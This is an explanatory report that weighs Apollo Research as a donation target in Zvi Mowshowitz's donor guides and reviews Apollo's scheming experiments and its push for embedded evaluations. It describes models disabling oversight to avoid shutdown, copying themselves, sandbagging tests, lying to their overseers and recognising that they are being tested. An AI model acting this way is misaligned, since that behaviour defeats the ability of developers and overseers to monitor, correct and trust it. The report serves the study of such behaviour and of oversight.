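# Apollo Research and Marius Hobbhahn as a donation target in Zvi Mowshowitz's nonprofit reviews

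## What Mowshowitz recommended, and who Apollo Research and Hobbhahn are

Apollo Research is an AI safety organisation in London that tests the most capable AI models for deceptive behaviour, often before the developers release them. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded it in May 2023 and has led it since. It began as a project hosted by a registered charity, and in January 2026 it announced its move to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. Two months earlier, Apollo appeared in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a long guide for donors by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mostly about AI. Mowshowitz gave Apollo his top confidence rating and explained it in little more than a hundred words. How much weight a donor should give his recommendation depends largely on what he had looked at when he wrote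 it.

### Apollo and the problem it studies

Apollo mainly studies scheming, which means an AI model covertly pursuing a goal its developers or users did not intend, while hiding its aims or abilities. An office manager would be scheming if, when asked to find the best supplier at a fair price, they gave the contract to a cousin's firm and then wrote a report in which the cousin's bid won on merit. Choosing a poor supplier could be incompetence, but falsifying the report makes it scheming. The false report also makes the manager hard to catch, because the employer knows the manager's work mostly through reports.

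When Apollo Research introduced itself on 30 May 2023, its founders described "strategic AI deception", in which a model seems to share its developers' aims but does not, and hides this. They called it a crucial step in many scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe. They thought detecting it came before most remedies, because developers who cannot tell an honest model from a deceptive one cannot tell whether a new training method has worked, and lawmakers have nothing concrete to legislate about.

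The founders' main tool was the evaluation, or eval, a test of what a model can do (its capabilities) or tends to do (its propensities). They planned to break deception into parts and measure each one separately. A tester can check whether a model has goals, whether it reasons about how to achieve them, and whether it understands its own situation, all without getting it to carry out a full deception. The founders compared this to pointing out that someone owns enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one. They also planned research in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, because they expected sufficiently capable models to fool any purely behavioural test.

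The founders acknowledged that good tests would not make AI safe, since somebody would still have to work out how to build models with the right aims. But tests could give developers several tries at that problem where they might otherwise have had one. The founders also hoped that public demonstrations of deception would shift the burden of proof, so that AI companies would have to show that their models were safe, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. Mowshowitz later made a similar argument for funding them.

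Apollo started with a team of eight. Its fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a registered charity that housed the project and received donations for it. A year later, Apollo Research (2024) reported 15 full-time staff, a partnership with the UK government's AI Safety Institute and a small governance team. It also acknowledged that a few projects had been far too ambitious and that fundraising had taken much of the leaders' time.

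Hobbhahn has degrees in computer science, cognitive science and machine learning from Tübingen in Germany, and Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* dates his doctorate there to 2020–2023. It was on Bayesian machine learning, which uses probabilities to represent the uncertainty in a model's conclusions. He was also a part-time fellow at Epoch, a research group that forecasts trends in AI, from June 2022 to April 2023, according to the CV on his website. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* records that an AI safety funder awarded him a nine-month stipend of $30,103 in July 2022, before Apollo existed, for independent safety research alongside his doctorate. He was 27 when a reporter for Prospect's *Can we make AI safe* met him in the Whitechapel co-working space where Apollo was then based. He runs Apollo and leads its evaluations team, according to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, and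 *Time* magazine put him on its 2025 list of influential people in AI.

### How Mowshowitz came to rate charities

Mowshowitz writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* full time with support from anonymous donors. His advice on giving grew out of his work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, created SFF in large part so that he could truthfully tell people that his donation decisions were out of his hands. Tallinn invites outside recommenders to judge the applications. Mowshowitz served as one in 2021, when he struggled to find enough worthy causes, and again in 2024 and 2025, when he found far more than the money could cover. He wrote *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) to point other donors towards the surplus, and the 2025 edition combines his findings from the 2024 and 2025 rounds.

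The fund's procedure, which Mowshowitz (2024) describes in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, explains a lot about the ratings. A group of "speculation granters" reads the applications and can send money immediately. A charity needs at least $10,000 from them to be guaranteed a place in the main round. Twelve recommenders then read, make calls, hold three or four three-hour meetings, and estimate how much good additional dollars would do at each charity. Tallinn and any other funders decide how much money each recommender controls. A program goes through the recommenders in turn, assigning each one's next $1,000 to the charity that person ranks highest, until the money runs out. A charity therefore does better with one enthusiastic recommender than with mild approval from all twelve, which may bring it little money.

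Each recommender had to judge well over a hundred charities, with roughly $1 million depending on those judgments. Mowshowitz, who likened the process to blitz chess, read most applications once and moved on. Even the applicants he favoured mostly got no more than 30 to 60 minutes on the phone. He was most confident when he had a single signal that was very hard to fake, such as a person he trusted vouching for the project or an accomplishment he could check himself.

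In both donor guides, Mowshowitz warns that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable" and that readers should assume no charity got the attention it deserved, except those he already knew from elsewhere. He advises people planning a gift that is large for them to do their own research, and those giving a small amount not to let the research become a reason to give nothing.

Each entry has two ratings. "Funding needed" is low if less than about $250,000 would probably fill the gap, medium if the gap is between that and about $2 million, and high if the charity could probably make good use of more. "Confidence" reflects how much he knows. High means he has enough information to be confident the charity is "at least a good pick". Even low confidence is praise, because he silently leaves out groups that he thinks would make poor use of more money. High confidence is common. Seven of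 the ten entries in Apollo's 2025 category, machine-learning research on alignment (getting AI systems to have the aims their makers intend), have it. His overall favourite that year was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong.

### The entry on Apollo

In the 2025 guide, Mowshowitz described Apollo's focus as scheming, evaluations and governance, and rated its funding need as medium and his confidence as high. He thought its subject was excellent and argued that Apollo was among the most likely places to produce "fire alarms" that make people "sit up and notice". His example was a demonstration for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, in which a language model under pressure deceived the people it was working for. He said Apollo would need serious money to do the whole job, and he hoped that the task being "highly legible" would help to raise it. He shared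 two papers that Apollo had suggested and concluded, "I can verify that they are the real deal and doing the work."

The fire-alarm argument is more about persuasion than engineering. A minister or journalist with no training in the field can understand that a model lied in a test, and this may persuade people whom theoretical warnings have not. The argument works only if the experiments behind the demonstrations are sound, because a false alarm damages credibility.

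Mowshowitz uses "legible" to mean easy for an outsider to understand and check. A legible charity can approach wealthy donors and institutions who know little about AI safety, which gives an individual donor a reason to give elsewhere. In the same guide, he urges readers towards causes whose value only they are in a position to see, because the best legible opportunities are "probably getting funded" already. But he also says that donors should not think only about what the next dollar buys, and that groups that have done exceptional work deserve support for having done it. A reader who accepts that has a reason to give to Apollo even if others would have filled its funding gap.

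Mowshowitz had printed most of this word for word in the 2024 guide, up to and including the hope about legibility. In 2025 he changed the description of Apollo's focus to name scheming and drop interpretability, lowered its funding need from high to medium, and added the two papers and the sentence of verification. He gave no reason for the lower funding need, which could mean that Apollo had raised money elsewhere or that he was less sure it could absorb more. The change ran against the trend, since he remarked that many more organisations now belonged in the high band. It also fits poorly with the old sentence about serious funding, which he kept.

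In the paragraph he carried over, Mowshowitz wrote that Apollo's "first year", which ended in May 2024, seems to have gone well. By November 2025 Apollo was two and a half years old, and the only achievement he described dated from its first six months. His wording for it also follows Apollo's first-year report almost exactly, so it looks more like a summary of Apollo's account than an independent judgement. He acknowledged in his introduction to the whole category that in 2024 he "didn't investigate too deeply" beyond what he already knew, since his funds were limited and direct research support was a lower priority for him, partly because other funders could judge it easily.

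The case for the 2025 rating rests mainly on one new sentence, and Mowshowitz did not say how he did the verifying. Given his habits as a recommender, it is a fair guess that he relied on the word of someone he trusts. That would be good evidence that Apollo's people are competent and sincere, but weak evidence about how much difference their work makes or what another $100,000 would add. Still, the rating can be read as a current judgment. Mowshowitz said that his confidence drops when his information goes stale, and he revised other entries in the category, raising one research group from medium to high because of its newer papers. He kept Apollo at high and added an endorsement.

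His conduct inside the fund supports the same conclusion. In the 2024 round he sat on the Freedom Track, a panel of three told to give extra weight to questions of freedom. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the track recommended a total of $3.29 million and nothing for Apollo. Apollo's $251,000 came from the six recommenders of the Main Track and from a calculated average of all twelve recommenders. He was deliberately saving his share for groups that would struggle to find other backers, and he wrote his public ratings for donors outside the fund, so the lack of a recommendation was not a judgment against Apollo. Still, he praised Apollo to readers without having made it a priority for the money he helped direct.

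### The entry on METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American evaluator in the same category, is the natural comparison for Apollo. When Apollo launched, its founders said that METR, then called ARC Evals, tested for a broad range of dangerous abilities, such as a model's capacity to copy itself or acquire resources, while Apollo would study deception in depth. The founders considered the two approaches complementary.

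| | Funding needed | Confidence | SFF recommendation that year | Freedom Track's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, 2024 | High | High | $251,000 | $0 |
| Apollo, 2025 | Medium | High | Not on the list | – |
| METR, 2024 | None | High | $204,000 | $2,000 |
| METR, 2025 | High | High | $548,000 | $265,000 |

Mowshowitz gave Apollo and METR the same confidence rating, but his written endorsement of METR is stronger. He called METR "the gold standard" for outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities and wrote that it had proven its value "even more so in 2025". He reported that a large grant had closed METR's funding gap in 2024 and that it was raising money again a year later. He also said it suits a donor from outside the field who has a large sum to give and needs a cause that is easy to justify. Apollo's entry has no such advice and no news of 2025 beyond the verification. A donor relying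 only on his reviews would have better reason to choose METR, at least for a gift in the millions, which is more than he thought Apollo needed.

Funding followed the same pattern. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $548,000 for METR, nearly half of it from Mowshowitz's track, though $428,000 of the total was a pledge to match other people's donations. It does not list Apollo. The fund gives no reasons for absences, and Apollo may not have applied, so its absence is little evidence about its quality.

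### December 2026

In *Giving Tuesday*, published on 1 December 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) explained that he had not had time for a third edition and offered a shorter post instead. He opens it with a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, his own small policy nonprofit, and promises his current top picks, with a focus on Lightcone Commons. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, presents that project in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* as a remedy for the shortage of good grant evaluators. The November 2025 entry therefore remains the latest on Apollo in the Big Nonprofits series, and Mowshowitz wrote it when donations to Apollo still went to a charity's project.

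## What Apollo's experiments on scheming found

Mowshowitz's fire-alarm argument depends on experiments that outsiders notice and that hold up to specialists' scrutiny. Apollo's early demonstrations drew wide attention and sharp criticism. Its later work addresses some of that criticism but is harder to explain to a government minister.

### The simulated stock trader, 2023

The demonstration Mowshowitz singled out in his donor guide was a simulation in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, managed a stock portfolio. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a UK AI Security Institute critique of scheming research, describes the set-up. The model received messages that put it under pressure, such as an email from a manager who wanted better results next quarter because the company was doing badly. Another employee gave it an insider tip about a trade likely to be very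 profitable. In some runs, the model traded on the tip, wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit to using inside information, and then gave a false account when it had to report to its manager.

According to Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023), GPT-4 behaved this way "consistently" and repeated the lie when asked directly about the trade. The announcement gives no rate. In the paper, the researchers wrote that they had studied a single example and could not say how likely the behaviour was in practice. They offered it as evidence that the behaviour can happen.

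Apollo showed the result to leaders from government, civil society and AI companies on 1 November 2023. It later listed references to the result by the BBC, by Bloomberg and at the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, as well as a talk at a machine-learning workshop. The demonstration is now dated as evidence about AI because GPT-4 is several generations old. One scenario also could never show how often models deceive people.

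### Tests of in-context scheming, 2024

A model that schemed well would look obedient, so researchers cannot just wait to see it happen. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024) describes how Apollo tested for it, and Alexander Meinke, the first author, explained the design in a talk of the same title. To scheme, a model must pursue a goal consistently, understand that its developers do not share the goal and are monitoring it, and conclude that it should work against them covertly. Apollo gave the models the goal and the knowledge, then watched whether they drew the conclusion. Apollo calls this in-context scheming because the goal comes from the task at hand.

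In Meinke's example, the model is named TrafficFlow and has standing instructions to put public transport ahead of general traffic. A user asks it to decide how to allocate traffic-planning resources. While reading the data, the model finds internal messages in which its developers say that they care more about general traffic, have a monitoring system, and will shut the model off if it does not do what they want. The model could adopt the developers' aim or openly pursue its own. In some runs, Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, instead reasoned that it had to disable the monitoring to avoid a shutdown, did so, and then carried out its own plan.

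Apollo ran six such scenarios on six models. In others, a model could try to copy itself elsewhere before a replacement arrived, secretly alter data, or deliberately do badly on a test (known as sandbagging). Five of the six models schemed in at least one scenario: Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's o1, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o never did, and only o1 schemed in all six.

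When Apollo then asked the models what they had done, Opus and Llama usually admitted to disabling the monitoring. Once o1 had schemed, it kept up the deception in over 85% of follow-up questions, according to the paper's abstract, which Mowshowitz reprinted in his commentary, *AIs Will Increasingly Attempt Shenanigans*. A 99% figure that also circulates comes from OpenAI's system card for o1, the report on tests and known risks that a developer publishes with a model.

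The system card also shows how much the wording of the instructions mattered. In the main version of the tests, Apollo told the model to achieve its goal in the long term and added that nothing else mattered. In a milder version, Apollo only stated the goal.

| Behaviour of o1 in the system card | Goal plus "nothing else matters" | Goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to disable oversight | 5% | Under 1% |
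| Manipulated data | 19% | 6% |
| Denied it or lied when confronted | 99% | 95% |

These models are also outdated now, but Apollo repeated the tests on newer ones in 2025. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that newer models schemed more on average, though results differed widely between tasks, and some of the more capable models schemed less on particular tasks. Training also affected the rates. In the milder versions of the tests, the released Claude Opus 4 schemed about half as often as an early version.

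The founders' plan to test the components of deception separately worked less well. According to a research note listed on Apollo Research's page *A Science of Scheming*, such precursor tests had limited power to predict the results of the full scheming tests. Apollo deserves credit for publishing a negative result about its own method.

### The role-play objection

Summerfield and colleagues work for the former AI Safety Institute, which was Apollo's government partner under that name, so they are not hostile outsiders. They compare scheming research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without working out how often such signs would occur by chance. That line of research collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee,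 Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues think strong goal prompts may work in a similar way. If a researcher tells a model that nothing else matters and then reveals that its developers want something conflicting, the model may only be following the more forceful instruction. They suggest an innocuous version, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If the model wavered between the two, its behaviour would be formally the same as in many scheming papers, but nobody would be alarmed. They also compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, since an audience learns little from the performance about how the actor behaves at home. Researchers can therefore learn little from invented scenarios that make bad behaviour attractive about how often it would occur in ordinary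 use.

Hobbhahn had conceded much of this before the critique appeared. In a December 2024 statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that Apollo did not claim its scenarios were realistic, that models behaved this way in the real world, or that current models could cause a catastrophe by doing so. He thought the right reaction was to be "slightly more concerned", because people could no longer assume that models were incapable of scheming. The objection has little force against a claim about capability, since a model that schemes when prompted to is still capable of scheming.

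The objection is much stronger against claims about models' propensity to scheme. Apollo had expected the forceful wording to override a model's own inclinations, so that the tests would measure only its ability. After testing newer models, Apollo acknowledged that its scores reflected both and that the two were hard to separate. A model that schemes in 70% of runs may be no more capable of scheming than one that schemes in 30%. Apollo also called its environments "quite toy" and said it was unclear how the results carried over to real use.

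Hobbhahn's best counterexample is a sandbagging test in which Apollo gave the model no goal. He described it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, after the critique appeared, though not as a direct reply. The model has to solve simple maths problems, and it learns from its environment that a high score will lead the developers to remove its mathematical ability. Some models then work out how many answers to get wrong so that the result looks plausible, and they write that they want to keep the ability. Hobbhahn concludes that they acquired this preference in training, though he hesitates to call it a goal. Summerfield and colleagues' summary of Apollo's sandbagging work describes a version in which the model did have a goal, so their point about competing instructions does not explain the result without one.

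A broader form of the objection still applies, because removing the goal does not remove the signs of a test. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested that these signs might prompt a model to play the part of an AI undergoing a safety test, and that such AIs are often deceptive in stories.

Mowshowitz was not much troubled by any of this. He argued that a model that disables its monitoring while acting out a deceptive role has still disabled it. He also thought people would certainly give AI systems single-minded goals, sometimes on purpose, and that more capable models would find more situations in which deception works. He agreed with one sceptic, Nabeel Qureshi, that when o1 was told to pursue a goal single-mindedly, the surprising result was that it left the oversight alone in 95% of runs. Apollo's Meinke said the team was not claiming that any model was in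 fact scheming, but Mowshowitz thought o1 plainly was in some runs. His argument is a good reason to worry about future systems, but it does not show how often models deceive people in normal use.

Mowshowitz had gone through Apollo's best-known paper in detail a year before he vouched for the organisation, so his endorsement was based on more than the short entry in his donor guide. His commentary on the paper also complicates his case for fire alarms. He thought it predictable that many unconcerned people would dismiss the paper, or even become less concerned, while others exaggerated it. He found the paper careful but said it "did not make it easy" for a hurried reader to understand it correctly. When someone joked that the fire alarm for advanced AI had finally gone off, Nate Soares, who has long warned about the technology, replied that this was only smoke coming in under the door, which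 would not get everyone to stand up and leave.

### Training against scheming, 2025

In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a study that tried to reduce scheming as well as detect it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. Covert actions are easier to count than scheming because researchers don't have to establish what long-term goal, if any, lies behind them. OpenAI did most of the training. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, and had limited access to the models' hidden chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer.

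The method was deliberative alignment, in which developers train a model to read written principles and reason from them before it acts. The first principle was to take no covert actions and not to deceive strategically. Others required the model to treat any instruction to the contrary as a violation, report breaches, assume the worst when in doubt, and refuse and alert someone if it could not comply. The researchers hoped that a model that reasoned from principles would apply them in situations it had not seen before, whereas punishing deception might only teach it not to get caught.

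They tested this on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built separately from the training material. Covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, and those by the smaller o4-mini from 8.7% to 0.3%. A few serious failures remained. The design addresses some of the objections to the earlier work because it compares models before and after training and reports rates over many situations.

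The size of the fall is still hard to interpret because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. For example, a model might act covertly in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 35% of the tests, researchers will measure a rate of 13%. If training teaches it to recognise 98% of them, the measured rate will drop to 0.4%, even though the model would act covertly in real use as often as before.

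That example is deliberately extreme, and OpenAI suggests only that awareness of being tested may explain some of the reduction. But the researchers did show that this awareness affects behaviour. Covert actions became more common when they edited the models' reasoning to remove thoughts about being tested, and rarer when they inserted such thoughts. Awareness rose after the anti-scheming training, but it also rose during ordinary capability training.

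OpenAI also tested for deception in conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. The rate of deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. This is a real improvement for users, but much smaller than the roughly thirtyfold reduction in the scheming tests. OpenAI cautions that the two measures are not directly comparable and that it does not fully understand the difference. The model may have recognised the artificial tests more easily, though deception in ordinary chat may also be harder to train away.

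Newer models have made the problem worse. Apollo had already had to fix its older scenarios because models noticed implausible dates and files of the wrong size. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. In a post on joint work with Apollo, OpenAI acknowledged that this awareness had already influenced alignment test results. A low score for scheming is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it was in 2024.

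### From testing models to predicting them, 2026

Apollo changed its priorities in response. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announces a shift from scheming evaluations to a "Science of Scheming", which studies whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. Evaluations became the second priority because they cannot show what the next generation of models will do. This change is significant for a donor because the demonstrations that Mowshowitz praised for getting people's attention are no longer Apollo's main product.

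The first large result concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a grader, usually an automated program, scores a model's outputs and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A model may learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically.

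Researchers from Apollo and OpenAI separated them by changing what a model believes. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, in which the grader prefers one thing and the developers prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same tasks. The documents describe what each party wants but never how an AI behaves, so they give the model no behavior to imitate. Because the model learns the preferences in training, the tasks contain no suspicious statements about graders that might reveal the test.

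Both parties have to appear in the documents. In an early attempt, the team described the wishes of only one party at a time, and a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership also changed its coding style to suit an invented European law. It had inferred that the leadership would want it to obey the law. Setting two parties against each other removes this ambiguity. For a behaviour *f*, the measure is

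gap = logit(rate of *f* when the grader wants it and the developers do not) − logit(rate of *f* when the developers want it and the grader does not),

where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm keeps the measure informative when a behaviour is already very common or very rare. To check the method, the team trained three models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks it correctly identified whom each one served.

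They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but had to break the promise to finish the work. A late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finished work, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewarded finished work rather than honesty thus multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by almost 70 later on. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

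This is much better evidence than the stock trader experiment. It has two matched conditions, a baseline, a check against known answers and a trend over time, which is most of what Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. Højmark and colleagues are clear about its scope. The findings hold for the tasks they tested, mostly programming, and for versions of o3 that were never released to the public in that form. The documents may have differed in some unnoticed way that favoured one party. Reward-seeking also does not by itself show scheming, because the method does not distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal until nobody is watching.

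The result may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment during a training course, using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers, though one course project on a different model does not refute the finding about o3.

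Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test arguments they have so far mostly made in words. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards, over tricks that earn reward on only one kind of task. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reached a similar hypothesis from a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training was diverse enough.

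Apollo still observes current models. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might influence its later training. It did so unprompted, in scenarios that did not mention training, so the criticism that researchers scripted the behaviour is weaker here. A model would need this kind of reasoning to fake good behaviour until its training was over. In the examples they found, however, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared.

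## How Apollo and Hobbhahn try to influence AI companies and governments

Apollo has influence only if AI companies and governments act on its findings, because it cannot block a model's release or write a law itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published its results, including unflattering ones. There is much less evidence that either company, or any government, has changed a decision because of Apollo.

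### Testing a model before release

A pre-deployment evaluation begins when a developer lets Apollo use a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that is usually close to the final one. Apollo tests it in scenarios like those in its scheming papers, looking for sabotage, strategic deception and deliberate failure on tests, and compares the results with those of earlier models. The developer then reports the findings in the system card. Companies grant this access voluntarily and decide how much to give. With standard "black-box" access, evaluators can send the model inputs and read its outputs, but cannot inspect or alter what happens inside it.

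Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 such assessments between August 2024 and July 2026. Twelve were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta, so any influence Apollo has through them is mostly on OpenAI.

Apollo's verdicts have changed over that period. It judged GPT-4o, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of catastrophic harm through scheming. In February 2026, it found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, and beat the human baselines. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo reported only that it found no evidence of substantially higher risk than with the models it compared them to. This is a weaker assurance, because it leaves open whether the earlier models were safe enough. But these are one-sentence summaries, and the change of wording may be accidental.

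### The early version of Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research found that an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied. It advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, either publicly or internally. Anthropic published the advice in its May 2025 system card, along with examples of the snapshot trying to write self-propagating code, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

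Anthropic replied in the same document that its own testers had seen similar behaviour in early snapshots. It blamed much of the problem on the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and said further training had largely fixed this. The later version it released still schemed in Apollo's tests, but less than the earlier one.

So Anthropic did not release the version Apollo had warned about, but it had found the fault itself and would probably have fixed it without Apollo. Apollo clearly added a public warning from outside the company, which gave readers a reason to check whether the fix had worked.

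Nine months later Apollo declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in preliminary tests that it did not expect to learn much without substantial further work. Anthropic released the model anyway, and Apollo had no means of delaying the launch by withholding its assessment.

The best sign of a lasting change in a company's rules comes from OpenAI. When it published the anti-scheming study in September 2025, OpenAI said it had added scheming-related categories to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, and had renewed its partnership with Apollo. OpenAI's own staff also worked on scheming, so Apollo can claim only part of the credit.

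### Why Apollo wants to start earlier

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It gives three reasons for testing earlier. First, a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could use that time to run unauthorised copies of itself or corrupt its successor's training. Second, many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testers cannot learn about these from the model alone. The third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

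Deeper access would help with evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the AI-auditing organisation AVERI, points out that researchers in the anti-scheming study could measure the effect of this awareness only because they could edit o3's written reasoning, which black-box access does not allow.

Even reading a model's reasoning may not reveal whether it thinks it is being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned being tested only 0.8% of the time. Apollo and AVERI therefore want evaluators to be able to see these internal states, retrain the model, and test versions with fewer safety restrictions. They also propose that if a company's own testers needed some kind of access,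 outside testers should get the equivalent unless the company can show that it is unnecessary.

Apollo has proposed two forms of earlier scrutiny. In a training-run assessment, outsiders would examine how a developer made the model, including its intermediate checkpoints, training tasks and reward signals. This proposal follows from Apollo's research on reward-seeking, which compared checkpoints from a single run and could not have been done with the final model alone. In an embedded evaluation, which is broader, evaluators would work inside the company with lasting access to training, testing and internal use.

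Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows the question to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. Before continuing to build more powerful models, a developer should be able to support four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests did not reveal a tendency towards it.
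3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Developers would detect the reasoning behind it.

The fourth claim matters for the second and third because, if a model can plan subversion without leaving readable traces, a clean record in tests and in use may mean only that nobody noticed the subversion. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026) extends the scheme to the monitors that watch AI agents inside a company. Developers build these monitors from their own internal models, so the evaluators would check, among other things, whether the monitors cover all the agents and can be trusted.

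In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to employees'. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave the evaluators' findings little weight in development decisions.

### The pilot with OpenAI

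Two months later, Apollo got a chance to try the idea. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 16 November, announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to examine the four claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the same day, names METR, Transluce and Goodfire as other participants.

OpenAI promised Apollo selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, for the first stage of the work. It also promised relevant training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged, conversations with researchers, and computing power. Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on what training rewards and one on the other three claims.

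*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo on the terms for publishing its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can conclude. It may publish something it learned by talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

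Apollo calls this right to describe its own limits "meta-transparency". It guards against misleadingly favorable reports. But OpenAI could still remove the evidence for a critical conclusion, leaving readers to decide whether to trust Apollo without it.

Critics thought from the start that the access was too narrow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also wanted them to be able to interview employees, who could point out what outsiders had missed. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships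 with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the list.

Apollo shared some of these doubts. It had said earlier that the pilot's terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). By early December the disagreement was public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alexander Meinke, now Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the access OpenAI had initially intended to give. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued.

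The pilot has produced no findings yet. If Meinke's description is right and the scope does not widen, Apollo could at most test the first claim for one part of one model's training. It would learn little about whether models had attempted subversion inside OpenAI or whether anyone would have noticed.

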